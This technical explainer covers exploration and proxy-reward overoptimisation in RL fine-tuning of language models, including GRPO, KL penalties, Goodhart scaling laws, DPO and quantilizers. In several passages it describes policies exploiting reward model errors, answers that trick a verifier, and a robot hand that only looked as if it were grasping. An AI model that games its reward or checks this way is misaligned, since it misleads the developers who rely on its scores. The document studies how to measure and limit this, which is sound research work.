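# Exploration versus exploitation when training AI against proxy rewards

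## Background: what changes when the objective is only a proxy

A learner explores when it tries an option to learn its value, and exploits when it takes the option that has done best so far. Each trial can serve only one of these purposes, and much of statistics and machine learning concerns how to divide trials between them. The same choice comes up when developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, which means letting the model produce responses, scoring them, and making the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers usually cannot compute what they want from a response, so they train the model to increase a proxy reward, a score that only roughly matches what they want. The classical theory leaves out this mismatch, so it is a good place to start.

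### The two-armed bandit

The standard setting is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. A player has a fixed number of pulls and several machines with unknown payout rates. *Multi-Armed Sampling Problem and the End of Exploration* (2025) traces the problem to a 1952 paper by the statistician Herbert Robbins, although one method still in use dates to William Thompson in 1933.

Suppose machine A pays one coin on 60% of pulls and machine B on 50%, and a player who doesn't know these odds has 1,000 pulls. Each pull of B loses an average of a tenth of a coin compared with a pull of A, and the sum of these losses is the player's regret. A player who follows the greedy strategy, pulling each machine once and then always choosing the one with the better average, can get stuck on B. With probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, A pays nothing on its first pull and B pays a coin. A's average then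 stays at zero while B's stays above zero, so the player never pulls A again. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) begins its treatment of deliberate exploration with the greedy strategy because of failures like this.

A more careful player tries both machines a set number of times and then commits to the better one. With 25 pulls each, the trials cost only 2.5 coins, but the player commits to the wrong machine nearly a quarter of the time, and the expected regret over all 1,000 pulls is about 25 coins. With 300 pulls each, the choice is almost always right, but the trials alone cost 30 coins. The plan works best with about 100 pulls each, which brings the expected regret down to roughly 16 coins. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) shows that the number of trials needed to tell the machines apart grows with one over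 the square of the gap between their average payouts, so halving the gap quadruples the trials.

One family of better plans picks the machine with the highest plausible rate instead of the highest observed rate, so a machine the player has hardly tried can still be chosen if its true rate might be high. According to *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), regret over T pulls grows roughly as T to the power 2/3 when the player tries first and commits later, but as the square root of T with the best methods. For a million pulls, ignoring constants, the regret is 10,000 in the first case and 1,000 in the second.

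All of these results depend on every pull paying out a sample of what the player actually wants. If B looked good only by luck, the player will find out by pulling it more. Exploring takes time and coins, but it cannot mislead the player in the long run.

### The fine-tuning loop

Reinforcement learning on a language model has almost the same form. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) treats the prompt as the situation and the whole response as one action, with the next prompt drawn from a dataset regardless of the model's answer. The arms of this bandit are all the texts the model could write. There are too many to try them all, so which ones get tried depends on the model's own probabilities. The policy is this distribution over responses to a given prompt. Training starts from a model that can already follow instructions, and developers usually keep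 a frozen copy of it, the reference policy, as an anchor.

In each training step, the policy samples one or more responses to each prompt in a batch, and a scorer gives every response a number. The algorithm calculates how far each score is above or below the expected score for that prompt, then adjusts the model's weights to make responses that scored above it more probable and those that scored below it less probable. The next step samples from the updated policy. Exploration happens during sampling, and exploitation happens during the update.

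The scorer is often a reward model, a neural network that developers train on preference data. Labellers see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the network learns to give the preferred response the higher score. The usual form is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a labeller prefers response 1 to response 2 depends only on the difference between their scores:

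P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

A response that leads by one point has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that leads by two points has an 88% chance. Training maximizes the probability that this formula gives to the labellers' choices. Lambert reports that this stage used 33,000 prompts for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training method became the template for the field, and that labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt.

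When a program can check the result, developers don't need a reward model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a setup in which a response gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the correct one and 0 otherwise. Such verifiable rewards are harder to exploit than a reward model, but they are still proxies, because flawed reasoning can produce a correct final answer and a test suite covers only the cases its writers thought of.

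The step from scores to updates needs a standard of comparison. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), takes it from the other responses to the same prompt. The advantage of response i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the policy gives four answers to a maths problem and only the first is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43, so the right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. (The other common convention for the standard deviation gives +1.5 and −0.5; *OR Else* (2026) points out that the estimate depends on this choice as well as on the group size.) If all four answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Large groups make that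 less likely, and DeepSeek sampled 64 responses to each question. In a group of 64, a lone correct answer gets an advantage of about +7.9, so a rare success changes the policy a lot. If a scoring mistake puts one response above 63 equal ones, that response also gets about +7.9, and the size of its lead makes no difference because the formula divides by the standard deviation.

PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the older algorithm on which GRPO is based, trains a second network to predict the remaining reward at each token (a word or piece of a word). It measures the advantage against that prediction instead of a group average. This means it can give some parts of a response more credit than others, but it requires keeping another large model in memory.

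### Measuring what training has done to the policy

Two quantities recur in all work on this subject. KL divergence measures how far the policy p has moved from the reference policy q:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) ln [p(y) / q(y)]

The sum runs over all possible responses y, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Entropy measures how spread out the policy itself is, without regard to any reference:

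H(p) = −Σ p(y) ln p(y)

For example, a prompt might have only two possible responses, each with a probability of 0.5 under the reference policy. If training shifts the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1, the KL divergence is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or about 0.37 nats, and the entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.33. The two change together here only because the reference was evenly spread. If the reference probabilities are instead 0.9 and 0.1 and training swaps them, the entropy stays at 0.33 while the KL divergence is 1.76. Real models can produce too many texts to sum over, so algorithms estimate both quantities from samples.

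Training usually also penalizes KL divergence. Lambert gives the objective as the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy, so a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. DeepSeek set β to 0.04.

### True, proxy and gold rewards

Developers want to raise the true reward, but training cannot fully observe it. This makes it hard to measure how badly a proxy fails, because researchers would have to collect new human judgements at every stage of training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. They called its output the gold reward and used the model to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, then optimised policies against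 the smaller models. The gold score rose at first and later fell.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still uses this design, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the design measures the gap between the proxy and the labels, but not the gap between the labels and what people actually want. Their example is a robotic hand that was trained on human feedback to grasp a ball but learned only to look as if it were grasping it. Gold-reward experiments may therefore understate the problem.

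### Where the score is least reliable

A reward model should be most accurate where it had the most training data. That data consists of comparisons between responses written by an earlier version of the policy. As training continues, the policy's responses look less and less like those, and Gao and colleagues argue that this weakens the link between proxy and gold reward. Their example is a reward model trained on data in which the longer answer was always the better one. It learns to score longer answers higher without limit, which is wrong beyond some length. Exploration, which means trying responses whose value is not yet known, therefore tends to lead the policy to responses where the score is least reliable.

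Suppose the player at the two slot machines no longer sees coins, only the reading of a meter calibrated mostly on machine A. The meter reads 0.6 for A, which is correct, and 0.7 for B, whose true rate is still 0.5. Every careful method in the bandit literature settles on B. Further trials only make the player more confident in the wrong answer, and the regret over 1,000 pulls approaches 100 coins, while a player who stayed with A out of habit would have had zero regret.

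The meter could equally have read too low, and a reward model can err in both directions on unfamiliar text. These errors do not cancel, because training reinforces the responses that score highest. If the policy tries many unfamiliar responses, the highest-scoring ones will include more than their share of responses that the reward model overrates, while underrated responses are less likely to be reinforced. There is still reason to explore, because some unfamiliar responses may be better than anything the reference policy usually writes, and the policy has to try unfamiliar responses to find them.

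### Exploration, diversity and closeness to the reference

Exploration, diversity and closeness to the reference policy tend to occur together at the start of training, when the policy is still a copy of the reference, its outputs are usually varied, and it is sampling responses that nobody has scored. Each can also occur without the other two, so one is not a reliable sign of the others.

A model can be close to its reference policy, diverse, or exploring without being either of the other two. Suppose the prompt is "tell me a joke" and the reference nearly always tells the same joke about a scarecrow. A finished model that also tells this joke nearly every time is close to the reference, with a KL divergence near zero, but it is not diverse, and it is not exploring because its training is over. A second finished model picks evenly among twenty limericks that the reference would almost never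 write. It is diverse, with an entropy of about 3 nats, but it is far from the reference, and it is not exploring because no one scores the limericks or trains on them. A third model is still in training. At each step it tells exactly one joke, of a kind the reference would almost never tell, then tries a small change to its weights and keeps the change if the new joke scores higher. This model is exploring, although its entropy is zero at every step and it is far from the reference.

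The distinction matters in practice because developers can easily measure the KL divergence and may treat it as a stand-in for the rest. Gao and colleagues warn that a policy can drift in ways unrelated to the reward, which raises the KL divergence without improving either the proxy or the gold reward. Conversely, a very small but well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal while barely increasing the KL divergence.

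A KL penalty does not guarantee variety either. In *LAD*, Li and Li (2026) trained a policy on a 50-armed bandit whose good arms formed three separate clusters. The policy started with equal probability on every arm, and after 4,000 steps GRPO had concentrated it on a single arm, even with a KL term in the objective. This result is enough to serve as a counterexample, but it comes from a toy problem in a paper that proposes a rival method, and the KL term tied the policy to a recent version of itself rather than to the starting point.

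### What exploration is for

The most familiar purpose of exploration is to find responses that score higher. DeepSeek's researchers compared fine-tuning a model on correct answers sampled from its initial version with fine-tuning it on correct answers sampled from the current version as it changed. The two methods performed about equally well early on, but the second was clearly better later. However, what such sampling can find seems limited. In the same work, reinforcement learning improved the accuracy of the answer that a majority of samples agreed on, but it did not improve pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. The researchers concluded that training had made correct answers more probable where the model could already produce them, and had added little to its underlying abilities.

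A second purpose of exploration is to gather data that corrects the proxy. DeepSeek also tried a version of GRPO that periodically builds new training data for the reward model from the policy's latest responses, mixes in 10% of the older data, and continues with the updated reward model. Two rounds of this improved results, the first more than the second. Gao and colleagues likewise recommend collecting fresh human feedback during training to limit overoptimisation. A response that scores very well but turns out to be bad is therefore useful, provided it gets labelled. Otherwise the ordinary update reinforces it. A program can supply the label for mathematics, but most of what people want from a language model has to be labelled by a person, which is slow and expensive.

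Exploration can also help when the proxy may be wrong, because the policy keeps sampling responses that now score a little lower but that a better reward model might rank first. Reinforcement learning tends to reduce entropy, and in GRPO, a policy that puts all its probability on one response produces groups of identical responses. Their rewards are equal, so their advantages are zero, and the scores can no longer change the policy, even after developers repair the reward model.

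## How hard a proxy can be optimised before it fails

Optimisation pressure is how strongly a procedure selects for the proxy reward. Training for more steps raises the pressure, and so does drawing more samples and keeping only the highest-scoring one. Under light pressure, the policy mostly learns what the proxy gets right, but heavy pressure leads it to settle on responses that the proxy overrates. Developers need to know roughly where the gains stop, and Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of this in 2022.

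### The 2022 experiments

The experiments compared PPO with best-of-n, a much simpler method that doesn't change the model's weights. Best-of-n samples n responses to a prompt from the reference policy, scores them with the reward model and returns the highest-scoring one. Drawing more samples increases the optimisation pressure, as does running more training steps in PPO.

Gao and colleagues used GPT-3 models as policies, most with 1.2 billion parameters, and first fine-tuned them on human demonstrations. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one with the higher gold score. The researchers held back a tenth of these comparisons for testing and trained the proxies on the rest. They then optimised the policies increasingly strongly against each proxy and recorded how the gold score changed.

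They also printed the answers that a proxy with 12 million parameters scored highest for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 samples was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. The best of 30,000 described a pothole that lets water through, and scored 0.95 on the proxy and 0.55 on the gold model. The gold model scored the pothole above the sponge, so its errors matter too. Scores on single prompts are often this erratic, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

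### How far best-of-n moves the policy

To plot the gold score against distance, Gao and colleagues needed the KL divergence between best-of-n and the reference policy. A short formula supplies it. Rank all the responses that the reference policy could write by proxy reward, and give each a position u between 0 (the worst) and 1 (the best), spaced so that a single sample is equally likely to land anywhere in between. The best of n samples lands near the top much more often. Its position has the density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so the very best responses become n times as likely and the poor ones almost vanish. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density over the winning samples, for which ln u averages −1/n:

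KL = ln n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The reward grows slowly with this distance. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, considered rewards whose tails under the reference policy are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation σ. He proved that no policy can then raise the average reward by more than σ√(2·KL). A better algorithm cannot get around this limit, because it depends only on the rewards and the reference policy. If the rewards are exactly Gaussian, best-of-n comes close to it:

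| Samples (n) | KL divergence (nats) | Average gain of best-of-n | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.77σ | 1.92σ |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 3.24σ | 3.44σ |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 4.27σ | 4.47σ |

Going from 16 samples to 60,000 multiplies the cost by 3,750 and the gain by about 2.4.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that the KL formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper bound. In its example, a model has two equally likely answers, one better than the other. However many samples it draws, best-of-n can at most give the better answer every time, a KL divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 1.8 nats for 16 samples and keeps growing with n. It is accurate when the same response is unlikely to turn up twice among the n samples. If no response has a probability above δ, the error is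 at most 2n(n − 1)δ, so guaranteeing a small error with 1,000 samples requires δ to be far below one in a million. Long answers usually meet that condition, unlike one-word answers.

### Where the gold reward peaks

Gao and colleagues used d for the square root of the KL divergence and fitted one curve to each method. R is the gain in gold reward over the reference policy:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

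Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly it curves downward later. The gold reward peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β ln d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gain is β times that value of d.

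Invented coefficients show how much β matters. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n peaks at d = 2.5, which is 6.25 nats or about 1,400 samples. The gain would fall to zero at 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion samples. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak comes at 1 nat, or about six samples, and by about 150 samples the policy is no better than the reference. With these same coefficients, the reinforcement learning formula peaks at 7.4 nats and returns to zero at 55. Whatever the coefficients, the gain reaches zero at four times the peak's KL divergence for best-of-n and at 7.4 times for reinforcement learning.

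Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n law after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and the curve still held when they ran the experiment with 60,000. The reinforcement learning law is less certain. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it cannot be right near that point, and the researchers chose it because the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse. They never found a satisfactory formula for the proxy score.

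Larger proxies can be optimised harder before they fail. In the reinforcement learning runs, α stayed the same for all proxy sizes, while β fell smoothly as the proxies grew. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons did not raise the gold score, but using four times as many fresh comparisons raised it substantially.

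Policy size had little effect on where the gold score peaked. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training, but both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. If this held generally, developers could find the peak on a small model and stop training a large one at the same KL divergence, but two sizes of GPT-3 are thin evidence for that. Gao and colleagues also warn that their laws may not hold once models are capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately, which theirs were not.

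### Why the same KL divergence can mean different pressure

At equal KL divergence from the reference policy, reinforcement learning gained less than best-of-n and also overoptimised less. Best-of-n only reweights the reference policy's outputs, and its KL divergence grows with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the policy the last step produced. Without a penalty, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, and part of the policy's movement is unrelated to the reward.

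Suppose the reference policy chooses between British and American spelling at random, independently for each word, and a response contains 20 words where the two differ. If training happens to make the policy always use American spelling, the KL divergence is 20 × ln 2, or 13.9 nats. That is more than best-of-60,000 sampling produces, even though the reward may not have changed.

Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is a good measure of optimisation pressure within one method but a poor one for comparing methods. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, reinforcement learning and best-of-n looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in proxy score to match best-of-n's gold score, but its gold score peaked higher.

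### The KL penalty and early stopping

Early stopping means ending training before the gold reward starts to fall. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty, which reduces the policy's reward as it moves away from the reference, had a similar effect. With a stronger penalty, the policy reached a higher proxy score at any given KL divergence, but its gold score at that divergence was the same as without a penalty. The penalty only made the policy stop moving away from the reference sooner, as ending the run early would have done.

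The researchers caution that this result may depend heavily on their training settings. PPO also limits how far each update moves the policy from a recent version of itself, which slows its drift from the starting point. This indirect limit seemed to lead to less overoptimisation than the explicit penalty, and the researchers did not know why.

The proxy score keeps rising after true performance peaks, so it can't show when to stop optimising. In an experiment, researchers can find the peak with the gold model. Outside experiments, developers have to collect fresh human judgements during training or rely on a curve fitted to earlier runs of the same method with a similar reward model.

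### Noise explains a shortfall but not a decline

The simplest account of a flawed proxy is that it equals the true reward plus independent random noise. A response with a very high proxy score then probably has both a good true reward and a lucky error. This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If truth and noise are both Gaussian with a mean of zero, the expected true reward of a response with proxy score s is

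s × (variance of the truth) / (variance of the truth + variance of the noise)

With equal variances, the fraction is one half, so a response that scores 4 on the proxy has an expected true reward of 2.

By the same arithmetic, noise of this kind cannot produce a peak in true reward. Let truth and noise each have a standard deviation of 1. The best of 1,000 samples then averages about 4.6 on the proxy and 2.3 in truth, and the best of 60,000 averages about 6.0 and 3.0. True reward is lower than the proxy score, but it always rises with more optimisation. The measured gold scores did fall, so something else must have caused the decline. One candidate is heavy-tailed noise, in which very large errors are less rare.

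Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to the extremal form of Goodhart's law, in which the relation between the proxy and the true reward changes outside the range the proxy was trained on. To put numbers on their example of a reward model that keeps rewarding length, let x be the length of a response, in standard deviations above the reference policy's average. The proxy score is x, and the true reward is x − 0.2x², which peaks at x = 2.5. If x is Gaussian, selecting for it raises it to about √2·d, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy. The true reward is then roughly d(1.41 − 0.4d), which has the same form as the best-of-n law and peaks at about 3 nats, even though the example contains no noise.

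On this reading, noise lowers α and extremal errors make up most of β, so the two need different remedies. Gao and colleagues calculate that retraining the reward model on fresh labels at k evenly spaced points during optimisation raises the final gold reward by βd ln k but does not reduce the loss caused by noise. If α = 1 and β = 0.5, four rounds would add about 1.9 to the gain of 1.36 at the old peak. The calculation, which the researchers did not test, assumes that the coefficients stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. DeepSeek's two rounds of retraining fit this pattern, since the first helped more, but two rounds are too few to confirm that the gain is logarithmic.

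### How much pressure a given amount of data supports

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the effect of dataset size. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proposes one, derived from a simplified model. The model has a large stock of possible responses whose gold rewards are independent draws from a Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Each response is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability p. Labellers compare M pairs of responses, chosen without knowledge of the rewards or of the prompts to come, and the reference policy takes no account of reward. If the policy may move at most K nats from the reference, its average gain in gold reward is at most

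σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The proof bounds the gain in two ways. The first bound comes from the limit on movement. By a general inequality, the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. The minimum of that expression is σ√(2K), which is Mroueh's limit applied to the gold reward. The second bound comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The comparisons carry no information about any other response, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. Even a policy that knew the exact rewards of the compared responses could do no better than pick the best of about 2pM Gaussian draws, which gains at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)) on average.

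For example, with 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, about 6,000 of the compared responses suit the prompt. The logarithm of that number is 8.7 nats, so the gain cannot exceed 4.2σ. Ten times as much data raises the logarithm to 11 nats and the ceiling to 4.7σ. The paper's advice is to let the KL budget grow with the logarithm of the data. Nobody can measure p directly, so developers can't use this advice to choose an initial budget, only to raise it by about 2.3 nats when they have ten times as much data.

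To test the law, the researchers trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 preference comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They ran best-of-n with up to 8,192 samples on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold score each proxy reached. For the smallest proxy, with 0.6 billion parameters, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80% for a curve in √M and 57% for a straight line. The peak score clearly grows slowly with more data, but it is harder to tell whether it follows √(ln M) exactly. Plain ln M explained 99.0% of the variation for the same proxy, and did slightly better than √(ln M) when the labels were noisy. For the two larger proxies with noiseless labels, √(ln M) fit better than ln M by a statistically significant margin.

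The fit is better evidence for the shape of the law than for the mechanism behind it. In the model, a policy gains nothing from responses outside the comparisons, but every response in the test answered a prompt the proxies had never seen. Real reward models generalise from one response to similar ones, and the model represents all of this generalisation with the single number p. The gold scores were also not Gaussian, and the experiments selected or reweighted existing samples instead of training a policy.

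The formula also predicts that gold reward levels off, whereas the measured curves fall. In the theory, the best proxy scores each response at its expected gold reward given the data, so optimising it harder never lowers gold reward on average. An actual reward model has no such guarantee, and exceeding the budget can undo some of the gain already made.

### Overoptimisation without a reward model

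Some methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons. The best known is DPO (direct preference optimisation). It starts from the fact that the policy with the highest expected reward, minus β times the KL divergence, gives each response a probability proportional to its reference probability times e^(r/β). (This β is the strength of the KL penalty and has nothing to do with the coefficient in the two laws above.) Solving for the reward gives

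r(y) = β ln [p(y) / q(y)] + a constant

where p is the policy and q the reference. Putting this into the Bradley–Terry formula cancels the constant, because only the difference between two rewards counts there. What remains is an ordinary classification problem, in which the policy learns to raise the preferred response relative to the other one.

These methods overoptimise too. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, with seven penalty strengths each, and had GPT-4 compare the results with the summaries in the dataset. As the KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell. With weak penalties, the 6.9-billion-parameter models often performed best after a quarter of one pass through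 the data. The smallest model began to overoptimise almost at once. The largest showed little or no decline under IPO, whose loss function aims for a fixed margin between the two responses instead of an ever larger one.

Gao's reinforcement learning law fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. The best-of-n law, which is quadratic in d, fitted about equally well, so the data do not favour either law. Rafailov and colleagues also looked for a training statistic that would indicate the decline, but neither the loss nor a model's accuracy at ranking pairs of responses was closely related to its win rate. This makes early stopping difficult without outside judgements.

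They argue that this happens because the comparisons leave most of the policy undetermined. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, all equally likely under the reference. One labeller prefers the first to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and nobody sees the third. The DPO loss is lowest whenever the first two have equal probabilities, whether each has one half or each has one in a thousand and the third has the rest. In a small simulated task, all three methods moved substantial probability onto sequences absent from the data.

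In these experiments the policy learned from a fixed set of comparisons, and none of its own responses were scored during training. So overoptimisation does not require exploration. A policy can start producing responses unlike any in the labelled data simply because the training objective does not rule them out.

### Quantilizers

All the methods so far optimise the proxy and rely on a penalty or a well-timed stop to limit the damage. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed limiting the optimisation itself. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduced her idea, the quantilizer, which ranks the actions in a reference distribution by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q. It picks from the best tenth when q = 0.1, imitates the reference distribution when q = 1, and becomes a maximizer as q approaches zero.

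A quantilizer limits expected harm even when the proxy leaves that harm out entirely and no one knows which actions cause it. It never makes any action more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the reference policy. Expected harm is the sum of each action's probability times its harm, so if harm is never negative, this sum also grows by a factor of at most 1/q. Suppose the reference policy causes 100 units of harm once in 10,000 actions, for an expected harm of 0.01 per action. The expected harm is then at most 0.1 for a 0.1-quantilizer and at most 1 for a 0.01-quantilizer. According to MIRI, quantilizing is also the best strategy available under such a cap on expected harm.

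Best-of-n has nearly the same property. A response can be chosen only if it appears among the n samples, which has probability at most n times its reference probability. Best-of-100 and a 0.01-quantilizer therefore share a worst-case factor of 100. The quantilizer's average pick is slightly better by the proxy reward, at the 99.5th percentile rather than the 99th.

Best-of-n sampling can make a response at most n times as likely, but a limit on KL divergence allows much larger increases. If a response's probability rises from one in a million under the reference model to 10%, and all other probabilities shrink in proportion, the KL divergence is only about 1.1 nats, the same as for best-of-7. Yet that response has become 100,000 times as likely, compared with at most seven times under best-of-7.

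*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested quantilization on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. In one, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward instead of for moving. Ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the flaws in all three tasks and did worse than the quantilizers. Compared with plain imitation of the human demonstrations, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did clearly better on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two, driving a car up a hill and playing video pinball. The quantilizers learned by imitating the top-scoring fraction q of the demonstrations. Pinball had only 380 demonstrations, so q = 0.01 left about four to learn from.

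Carey also showed that the guarantee is useful only if there is a limit to how far the proxy can underrate an action. If only overrating is limited, the best guarantee comes from either plain imitation or plain maximization of the proxy. If neither is limited, only imitation has any guarantee.

Repeated choices also weaken a quantilizer's protection. With q = 0.1, each choice can make an action up to ten times as likely as it is under the base distribution, so ten choices in a row can make a particular sequence of actions up to 10 billion times as likely. MIRI lists repeated games among the settings where quantilizers behave poorly.

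The more basic objection is that a quantilizer's safety depends on its reference policy. Making damage 100 times more likely is harmless if the reference causes serious damage once in a billion actions. If it causes damage once in a hundred actions, and those actions score highest on the proxy, a 0.01-quantilizer causes damage every time.

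## Staying close to the starting model is not the same as staying diverse

A KL penalty depends on the reference policy as heavily as a quantilizer does. The reference usually gives varied answers, and we can calculate whether the penalty preserves that variety, because the policy that penalised training aims for has a simple formula, which is also the starting point for DPO.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

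Let p be the policy, q the reference and r(y) the proxy reward of response y. The objective is the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence:

J(p) = Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) ln [p(y) / q(y)]

Since r(y) equals β ln e^(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(p) = −β Σ p(y) ln [p(y) / (q(y) e^(r(y)/β))]

The product in the denominator need not sum to one over all responses. Dividing it by its sum Z gives a proper distribution,

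p*(y) = q(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

and the objective becomes β ln Z − β KL(p ‖ p*). The policy has no influence on the first term. The KL divergence is zero when p equals p* and positive otherwise, so p* is the only optimum. The penalty strength β plays the same role here as temperature does in simulated annealing: the lower it is, the more the best-scoring options dominate.

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret this formula as Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, e^(r/β) is the evidence from the reward, and p* is the posterior. Training then searches the distributions the network can represent for the one closest to this posterior.

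Without the penalty, the optimal model puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or on several if they tie. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and argue that it is separate from both poor exploration and a wrong reward. A learner that explored perfectly, by sampling uniformly from all possible texts, would still have the single best text as its optimum. A reward that captured human preferences perfectly would not help either, because people don't want a model that can write only one thing. They concede that a user may want only the best output in translation or summarisation, but a full distribution still shows how uncertain the model is.

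They credit the KL penalty with preventing this collapse, but admit that their account offers little guidance on choosing β. It also doesn't explain why reward in such training tends to grow in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. The case of Gaussian rewards gives a partial explanation. If the rewards have standard deviation σ, reweighting their distribution by e^(r/β) raises the average by σ²/β, at a KL divergence of σ²/(2β²). The gain is therefore exactly σ√(2·KL), the upper limit that Mroueh proved. This holds for the optimum at each β, but not necessarily for the policies training produces before reaching it.

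### Two equally good answers

Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another removes Z:

p*(y₁) / p*(y₂) = [q(y₁) / q(y₂)] × e^((r₁ − r₂)/β)

Suppose a maths problem has two correct solutions. The reference policy gives one with probability 0.09 and the other with probability 0.01, and is wrong the rest of the time. Correct solutions earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones earn 0. At β = 1, the optimal policy gives the two solutions with probabilities 0.21 and 0.023. At β = 0.1, these rise to 0.90 and 0.10, and wrong answers almost vanish. The ratio between the two solutions is 9:1 at every β. The rarer solution becomes equally likely only if its reward is higher by β ln 9, or about 2.2β. With DeepSeek's β of 0.04, the required difference is 0.088.

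Here are three policies that always solve this problem correctly:

| Split between the two solutions | Entropy (nats) | KL divergence from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 0.33 | 2.30 |
| 100% and 0% | 0 | 2.41 |
| 50% and 50% | 0.69 | 2.81 |

The policy that no longer uses the rarer solution is closer to the reference than the one that uses both equally. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) explains that the penalty works like two bonuses, one for entropy and one for writing text that is likely under the reference. Going from the first policy to the even split gains 0.69 nats on the entropy bonus but loses 1.10 on the likelihood bonus.

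### A flawed response that the reference almost never writes

Now suppose that all ordinary responses get the same score, but the reward model mistakenly gives a higher score to a flawed response with a reference probability of one in a million. The flawed response becomes more likely than all the others together once its score lead exceeds β ln 1,000,000, or about 13.8β. The change is abrupt. Its probability is 2% with a lead of 10β and over 98% with a lead of 18β. At β = 0.04, these leads are 0.40 and 0.72.

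Verifiable rewards have the same problem. If the model otherwise always fails a problem, an answer that tricks the checker scores 1 point more than the alternatives, which is 25β at the same setting. The optimal policy then cheats almost every time, even if the reference model would cheat only once in a million attempts. The formula gives the same result for a brilliant solution with the same score and rarity.

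The formula describes where training would end if it ran perfectly. In practice, a policy that samples 64 responses per prompt would produce a one-in-a-million response about once in 16,000 visits to that prompt. Limited exploration can therefore hide a flaw in the proxy reward that the penalty would not stop the policy from exploiting.

### Whether the objective itself causes collapse

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the usual objective reduces variety even when it is optimised perfectly. A mode is a cluster of probable outputs, and they count a policy as diverse only if every high-reward response has a high probability. A small β prevents this when rewards differ. If two responses are equally probable under the reference model and β = 0.001, a reward 0.1 higher makes one e¹⁰⁰ (more than 10⁴³) times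 as likely as the other. When rewards are equal, the ratio of the two probabilities stays the same as in the reference model, so the rarer response remains rarer by the same factor however small β is.

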